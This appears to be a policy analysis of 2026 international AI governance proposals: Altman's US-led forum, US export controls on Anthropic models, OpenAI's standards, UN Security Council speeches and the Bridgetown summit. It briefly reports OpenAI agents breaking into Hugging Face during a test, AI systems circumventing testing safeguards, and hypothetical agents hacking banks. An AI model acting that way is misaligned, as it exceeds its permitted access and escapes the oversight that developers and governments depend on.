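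OpenAI's plan also includes building an automated AI researcher, a goal in tension with slowing AI development. Altman and Pachocki expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that people will need such help to solve alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. If they are right, a slowdown would have to exempt safety research while limiting other AI research, even though both may use the same automated researcher.

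The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took their ideas to the G7 summit at Évian, France, on 17 June. Altman called for a forum that would set standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks, and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations", according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body working closely with other democracies. Amodei reportedly argued for structured access to frontier models, joint work on dangers such as bioterrorism, and limits on the chip trade that would exclude China.

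Lehane had wanted to include China in May, but he now spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries". He hoped that its standards would be a path to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", as quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). An OpenAI official said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis. The board is a modest model because its recommendations are not legally binding.

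### The article of 1 July

Altman turned Lehane's hope into an explicit exchange in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make "the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Providing access replaced hosting cooperation, which had been the forum's third task two weeks earlier.

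The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan printed the article in Arabic as *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (2026). In it, Altman suggests that countries could join the forum by committing to its rules. Companies in member countries would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return get dependable access to advanced systems. Government representatives and independent technical experts would sit on the forum, which could also oversee the AI laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. Altman thought the countries at the G7 summit would be an ideal starting point.

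He argued that every country deserves the technology, but that misuse by any one country could do serious harm, so each has an interest in the others following the standards. He warned that without global standards, the only choice would be tight restrictions, perhaps imposed by each country alone.

The table sets the forum beside the nuclear bargain.

| | Nuclear bargain | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|
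| What is on offer | Civil nuclear materials, equipment and information | Access to advanced AI systems |
| To whom | Any state in the system, expressly including poorer regions | Countries that accept the rules, and their certified companies |
| On what condition | No nuclear weapons, and safeguards on all nuclear material | Compliance with safety rules that nobody has written yet |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | Unnamed auditors |
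| Penalty for a breach | The IAEA's board can stop its help, ask for materials back and report to the Security Council | Loss of access, by implication |
| Duties of the leaders | Not to pass weapons on, and to negotiate towards disarmament | Oversight of their laboratories, by means not described |

Altman's article ties access to following rules more fully than anything OpenAI had published before. His 2024 fund offered compute to countries that adopted "democratic AI protocols", and OpenAI for Countries attached conditions about investment and security. The forum would add audits and, by implication, a penalty for breaking the rules.

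It is much less clear that the forum would restrain OpenAI. Altman describes audits for the companies that want access, but for the laboratories he states only the purpose of oversight, not how it would work. The threat of exclusion works on countries that depend on models developed elsewhere, but not on the United States, which would lead the forum and whose companies own the models. The article does not mention the power to slow frontier development, which Altman and Pachocki had requested three weeks earlier. As under the NPT, only the recipients' duties have a definite means of enforcement.

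The article also offers access but no money. OpenAI's plan for sharing money was for Americans. InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026) describes early talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI's shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation. Altman and other executives suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta put the same proportion into a joint fund, modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil. The plan would need an act of Congress. Divided among everyone on Earth, OpenAI's 5% would come to about $5 a person.

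### What the offer leaves open

Altman does not say what the rules would be. They might require a hospital to keep records of how it uses a model, or forbid a country from training any model above a certain capability. Most governments could easily accept a record-keeping rule, but a cap on training would limit national power in a way comparable to giving up a weapons programme.

The level of access members would get is just as uncertain. To attract governments whose citizens already have ChatGPT, the forum would have to offer unreleased models or a guarantee that nobody would cut off their access. Lehane's remark at Évian suggests it would offer the guarantee.

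Somebody would also have to decide when a member had broken the rules. The IAEA's statute gives that task to a board and specifies who sits on it. A prospective member of a US-led forum would want to know whether the decision belonged to a majority of members, to Washington or, in practice, to the company that supplies the model. The company could quickly cut off an expelled member's access to models that run on its own computers, but the exclusion might not be complete. American developers complain that Chinese firms use the outputs of the best American models to build cheaper rivals with fewer safeguards, as Claims Journal noted in May. An expelled member could do the same with outputs it had already collected.

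The hardest question Altman leaves open is whether a member such as France, home of the developer Mistral, could keep training frontier models to compete with OpenAI's. By comparison, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them. If members can train such models, the forum needs to audit training as well as use, or a dangerous project could grow inside a country in good standing. If they can't, the forum protects American companies from competition, and governments with their own AI industries have good reason to stay out.

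Countries might have alternatives to Altman's forum. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that within about six weeks of the G7 meeting, the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva for the first session of its dialogue on AI governance. China was also seeking its own institution. Altman's forum would have much less influence over its members if another group of countries offered good models on easier terms.

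### The order of 12 June

Altman's warning about restrictions imposed by single countries came just after the US had imposed one. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter applied only to Anthropic.

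Anthropic had launched Fable 5 publicly three days earlier. To be sure of complying, it had to "abruptly disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all our customers", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented because it covered merely using a model, and reported doubts about whether the law allows it.

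The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 in the week of Altman's article. By then OpenAI had agreed to offer its next models, GPT-5.6, first to a group of government-approved partners. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration's officially voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system in practice.

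An American company can therefore promise access only as far as the US government permits. The governments that promised to share nuclear technology also controlled its export, whereas Altman offered access that Washington partly controls. His forum could deliver it only if the United States also committed itself to providing access, for instance by granting a standing licence to every member that kept the rules. InternetUA asked whether the American authorities would hand such power to an international body so soon after using it alone. Capacity's report from Évian described Washington as opposed to multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage, which suggests they would not.

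The order also strengthens the case for a forum. Foreign governments and companies lost access without breaking any published rule, so published rules with a procedure for exclusion would be an improvement. President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". Altman told the G7 leaders that US law would govern OpenAI as "an American company", and that OpenAI recognised "the sovereignty of the democratic nations in this room", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). US law prevails when it conflicts with that sovereignty, as it did in June.

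### Enforcement

On the day Altman's article appeared, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published advice to the governments he was addressing. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' proposal on two conditions: governments and civil society must help write the standards, and the standards must be enforceable, because companies could otherwise treat them as suggestions.

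Brookings offers two models from finance, which would affect different parties. The Financial Action Task Force can blacklist countries that fall short of its standards on money laundering, which hurts them because their banks depend on foreign ones. The equivalent in AI is losing access to models or chips, which hurts recipients but not the leading developers. The Basel III rules on bank capital rely on each country's own regulators. That method could reach OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if Congress gave an American regulator the power to enforce the forum's rules against them. Brookings, which discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, is mainly concerned with market conduct, such as fair access to computing power for smaller firms. Its standards would need considerable additions to deal with catastrophic risk.

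SiliconANGLE noted that inspectors can walk round an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but the data centres where companies train frontier models reveal little to outsiders. This matters less for a rule that models must pass certain tests before release, because CAISI or a similar institute can test the finished model without knowing much about where it was trained. A limit on the pace of development is far harder to check, because inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing.

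Counting chips and measuring electricity would only partly verify a pause. Anthropic's agents spent about $18,000 on computing in their supervision experiment, far too little to show up in a data centre's power bill. If AI systems come to produce many advances through such small experiments, a developer could break an agreed pause without any large training run. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reported that critics of Anthropic's statement also feared competing countries would ignore a pause and take the lead. Anthropic responds that a pause must be verifiable to be credible, and that it will help develop ways to verify one. Altman's forum for testing and certification would be easier to enforce than the slowdown both companies requested in June, but it would restrain the leaders less.

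### The companies' motives

The companies also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that a developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, and that the current investment in data centres is based on having customers worldwide. Guaranteeing access for foreign countries would therefore also guarantee customers for OpenAI. Brookings called Hassabis's proposal for a standards body "obviously self-serving" but thought it worth accepting with changes.

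Plans to sell shares added to the suspicion. Two of the three companies were preparing stock-market listings as their chief executives left for Évian (Constantin, 2026, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*). Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public.

The timing of Anthropic's statement is compatible with either self-interest or sincere concern. A warning that a product may soon improve itself advertises the product, and a pause that binds everyone would preserve the leader's position. But investors pay for growth, so a company about to sell them shares takes a risk when it asks for the power to stop. The statement also includes some evidence against its own more dramatic figures, such as the acknowledgment that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the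 gain in productivity.

OpenAI replied that governments should make the rules. Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." In a policy blueprint published on 2 June, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide on safeguards. The blueprint would write state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI*. Together, this and the call for compulsory testing go further than the voluntary commitments of 2023, and the testing would apply to models that OpenAI was about to sell. Neither measure would let a foreign government inspect OpenAI or help decide how fast the company builds its next model.

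## September to December 2026: the proposal at the United Nations and the answers from governments

Altman presented OpenAI's case to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. OpenAI had published two policy documents earlier that month. In the first, it asked governments to agree on when AI development should slow down or stop. In the second, published two days before the meeting, it proposed technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore.

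### From a slowdown to standards

The first document, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), appeared on 9 September. Lehane wrote that AI agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development called for "more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for mandatory safety rules for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. Internationally, he wanted governments to find common ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He argued that a developer that could not meet a bar at full speed should put meeting it ahead of speed. Lehane was returning to the idea of a coordinated slowdown, which Altman and Pachocki had asked for in June and Altman had left out of his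 July article.

OpenAI's proposal of 21 September was narrower. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company called on the United States to lead other countries in developing global standards for frontier models. The work would build on the network of AI safety institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process. India and Kenya are the only lower-middle-income countries on that list. China, which Lehane had wanted to include in May, is not on it.

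The standards could cover how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including the share of a company's research that AI does on its own. They could also specify which automated research processes require immediate human review, and how companies should classify, track and report incidents on a common scale of severity. OpenAI warned that careless self-improvement could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. It cited an internal test in July during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. OpenAI called the incident a preview of the risks, though not a direct result of self-improvement.

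None of the three areas includes a rule on when to slow or stop. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses" and would not require governments to review or approve models before release. National governments would decide whether to put the standards into their own law, as they do with shared technical standards in aviation and finance.

The table compares the proposal with OpenAI's two earlier ones.

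| | Agency (May 2023) | Forum (July 2026) | Standards (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Efforts above a threshold of capability or resources | Advanced systems | Frontier models, identified by capability benchmarks |
| Powers | Inspect, require audits, restrict deployment | Audit and certify companies that want access | None of its own |
| Access offered | None | Advanced AI for those who follow the rules | None reported |
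| Limit on the pace of development | A possible yearly cap, agreed among developers | None | None |

Benchmarks solve one problem with the 2023 plan, because a test score still reflects what a model can do, however cheap training becomes. But testing a model requires access to it, whereas an inspector can count chips from the outside. Measuring automated research raises the same difficulty, since only the company has the figures, and a government would need its own law to check them.

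The September proposal did not include the offer of access that gave companies a reason to accept audits under the July forum, so a country that ignored the standards would lose nothing. OpenAI said the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models. This makes them fairer than a club but removes the main incentive to join one.

There is still a good case for starting with standards. Governments can agree on them without a treaty, and an inspectorate would need agreed measurements before it could enforce anything. Congress could also make the standards binding by writing them into law, as Lehane requested. They would then apply to OpenAI and its American competitors, which include most of the world's leading developers. But this would require the support of the US government, which said that same week that it did not want such a law.

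### The companies at the Security Council

France convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke first, and Altman largely agreed with him. Altman thought the two main dangers were that people could lose control of the future to AI and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands.

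Altman asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted incidents reported rapidly and shared through secure channels among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether the estimate is 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. This last condition is stricter than anything in the standards proposal because it applies before training begins. But unless a government legislates, the company that wants to train the model will also judge whether its own case is strong enough.

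Amodei told the Council that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control and misuse. The first is probably the easiest to agree on, because most countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. Verification is the hardest, and both chief executives left governments to work it out.

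Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into, joined remotely over a faulty connection. He also represented developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Altman said that standards should support both open and closed developers and should not lock in the lead of companies already ahead.

Reporters recorded no request from Altman or Amodei about access for poorer countries. Both men praised AI's benefits and warned against letting one company or country hold its power. Altman said that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else. But a rule against domination would not give computing power to a country without data centres, and the reported speeches did not include the July offer of access to those who follow the rules.

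ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". In their speeches, Altman and Amodei both promised to slow down if they recognised a threat. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," Altman said, adding that being in a race was no reason for rash decisions. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but that the problem was bigger than any one company.

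The releases are consistent with these promises, because a developer can release a finished model while slowing its work on the next one, and it has no reason to hold back a model that passes its safety tests. The problem is that each company decides for itself when a threat is serious enough to act on. Lehane's shared safety bars would have moved that decision to governments, but the three areas OpenAI proposed to standardise did not include them.

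### How governments answered

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right when they told the world "in stark terms" that it could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised that Britain would make the control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, returned to the nuclear comparison. As with the atom, he said, the world must regulate AI to "make the most of its potential and avoid the worst". Lewis Brown, Liberia's ambassador, warned against letting "the cost of today's hesitation" become a catastrophe.

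Other governments had already gone further than OpenAI. On the day the company published its standards, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued jointly with the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It cited capable AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Unlike optional standards, mandatory testing would restrain the leading developers. The obstacle is jurisdiction, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States, which none of these leaders governs.

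China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be able to choose AI technology as it sees fit. He warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that made other countries take sides, and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He urged countries to promote open-source models, as China does.

That is a rival offer of access, and in one respect it is more generous than Altman's, because a government could keep the model through any later dispute with the supplier. For the same reason, the supplier could not restrain how the government used it. The more capable such models become, the less a US-led forum can gain by threatening to exclude countries. Fu's objection to cliques applies to a forum of democracies, but less to the September standards, which any country could adopt.

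Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control of AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology". Kratsios thus kept the nuclear bargain's offer to share benefits but rejected international limits, including any on the leading developers. The offer would go to countries the United States considers friends, on terms that Washington sets through its export controls.

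### What Washington accepted

A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States, which OpenAI was asking to lead, "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

OpenAI's modest standards make more sense given that Kratsios refused a new governance structure. A list of technical definitions agreed through CAISI is not obviously such a structure, and Washington might accept a common severity scale for incidents while still refusing an inspectorate. But standards that remain acceptable to Washington because every government is free to ignore them cannot perform the functions of the agency Altman described in 2023.

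Trump was more open to dealing with China directly. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described tentative American outreach to Beijing before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House on 24 September, including a possible "deconfliction hotline". At the summit, the two governments agreed on a limited channel for AI. A hotline is useful if, for example, an AI agent breaks into a foreign network and the victim has to decide quickly whether another state has attacked it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It helped them avoid misunderstandings but did not limit the weapons either side built.

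At home, Trump hosted American technology executives on 29 September, and they signed a one-page accord on AI safety that has no penalties. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, describes it as a voluntary code of conduct. The companies, which included Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to police themselves and take steps "to build a positive future", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

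Less than three weeks earlier, Lehane had written that more than voluntary commitments were needed, so the accord OpenAI signed was weaker than its own stated minimum. He had also promised to build voluntary industry standards in the meantime, and the accord can be seen as a first step in that effort. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for a slower pace that month, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press ahead. The accord is unlikely to slow anyone down, because its text had to be acceptable to both Huang's company and Amodei's.

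### Bridgetown

Developing countries gave their fullest answer on 23 November at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted. In September, 135 leaders had already raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global south, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies together give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that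 run AI. They also asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She said that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to the UN's own report, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

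Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear technology accepted inspection in return for help. At Bridgetown, developing countries also asked for help, but they wanted controls on the countries and companies that already have AI technology. Neither Xinhua nor the UN's report mentions any promise by developing countries to limit what they would do with the chips.

This is partly because they have little to give up. A country with no large data centre cannot build a dangerous frontier model, so its promise not to build one would require no sacrifice and reassure nobody. The regional pools could change that. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) confirms a target of $3 billion. If the fund spent nothing on people or training, that would pay for about 100 megawatts at the price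 of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, or some 51,000 top chips. Ten regional pools would then have about 5,000 chips each.

A pool of that size is far too small for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations. But if training methods keep improving sixfold a year, a project that took over one regional pool for 100 days could match the result of such a run a year later. In practice many users would share the chips, and the leading developers would have built more capable models by then. A condition on use would still be relevant, and it would be easy to enforce because the operator of a shared pool can see who is using most of it. For example, a rule that no one may train a model above an agreed capability on the pool without testing it would make access conditional on restraint, with little effect on the hospitals and universities the pool is meant for.

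Developing countries can also contribute to safety directly. A brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, published the day before the summit, found that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers in those countries can find failures that laboratories in California would miss. Funding local testing would therefore serve both development and oversight, which makes it easier to justify to donors concerned mainly with safety.

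The summit's more than 250 delegates included people from technology companies, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread in the global south needed to speed up. The news reports mention no company that promised chips, money or free use of its models. For comparison, Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, about 27 times the target of Guterres's fund.

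### Conditions that buyers could set

Mottley suggested that small countries could get some control through the terms of sale, without waiting for a treaty. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes: "It has to be a condition of the sale." The US government had used a similar power in June, when it cut foreign customers off from Anthropic's models. Mottley also thought a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

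Such a switch would protect Barbados from a model that misbehaved there, but it wouldn't affect how the next model is built. Barbados is also too small a market to dictate terms to a company like OpenAI, though a group of countries would have a better chance. Caricom, the Caribbean community, has agreed to set up a commission to advise on a regional approach to AI, and a common purchasing contract would be a natural task for it.

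In a video message to Bridgetown, President Macron made a similar argument for much larger markets, saying that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a country's market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. According to Teige's *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (2026), governments, researchers and some of the biggest AI companies had pledged at a meeting in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

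Macron would cut developers that refuse the rules off from customers, which would put pressure on the companies creating the danger, whereas Altman's July forum would withhold models from countries that break the rules. Macron's threat could work because Europe is a large market and developers need customers worldwide to recover their costs. Carrying it out would also hurt Europe, because European firms would lose access to the best models and the US government might retaliate. Even a binding pledge to test models and share warnings would leave each company free to decide how fast to develop its next model.

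### A deadline for the next Secretary-General

At the close of the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice. He also said AI models must not develop faster than people's ability to keep them safe.

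The framework and OpenAI's September standards both cover testing and incidents, but the framework adds independent oversight and help for countries that can't afford to take part. It does not make that help conditional on compliance. It is also unclear how firm the commitment would be. Elsewhere in his remarks, Guterres asked member states only to "begin discussions", and a reporter at the press conference described the framework as not binding.

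Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. He said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly to "maintain control of our world". The year he set ends in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20. Governments would therefore consider Miliband's plan for a single set of global standards at about the same time, in a smaller group that includes both the United States and China.
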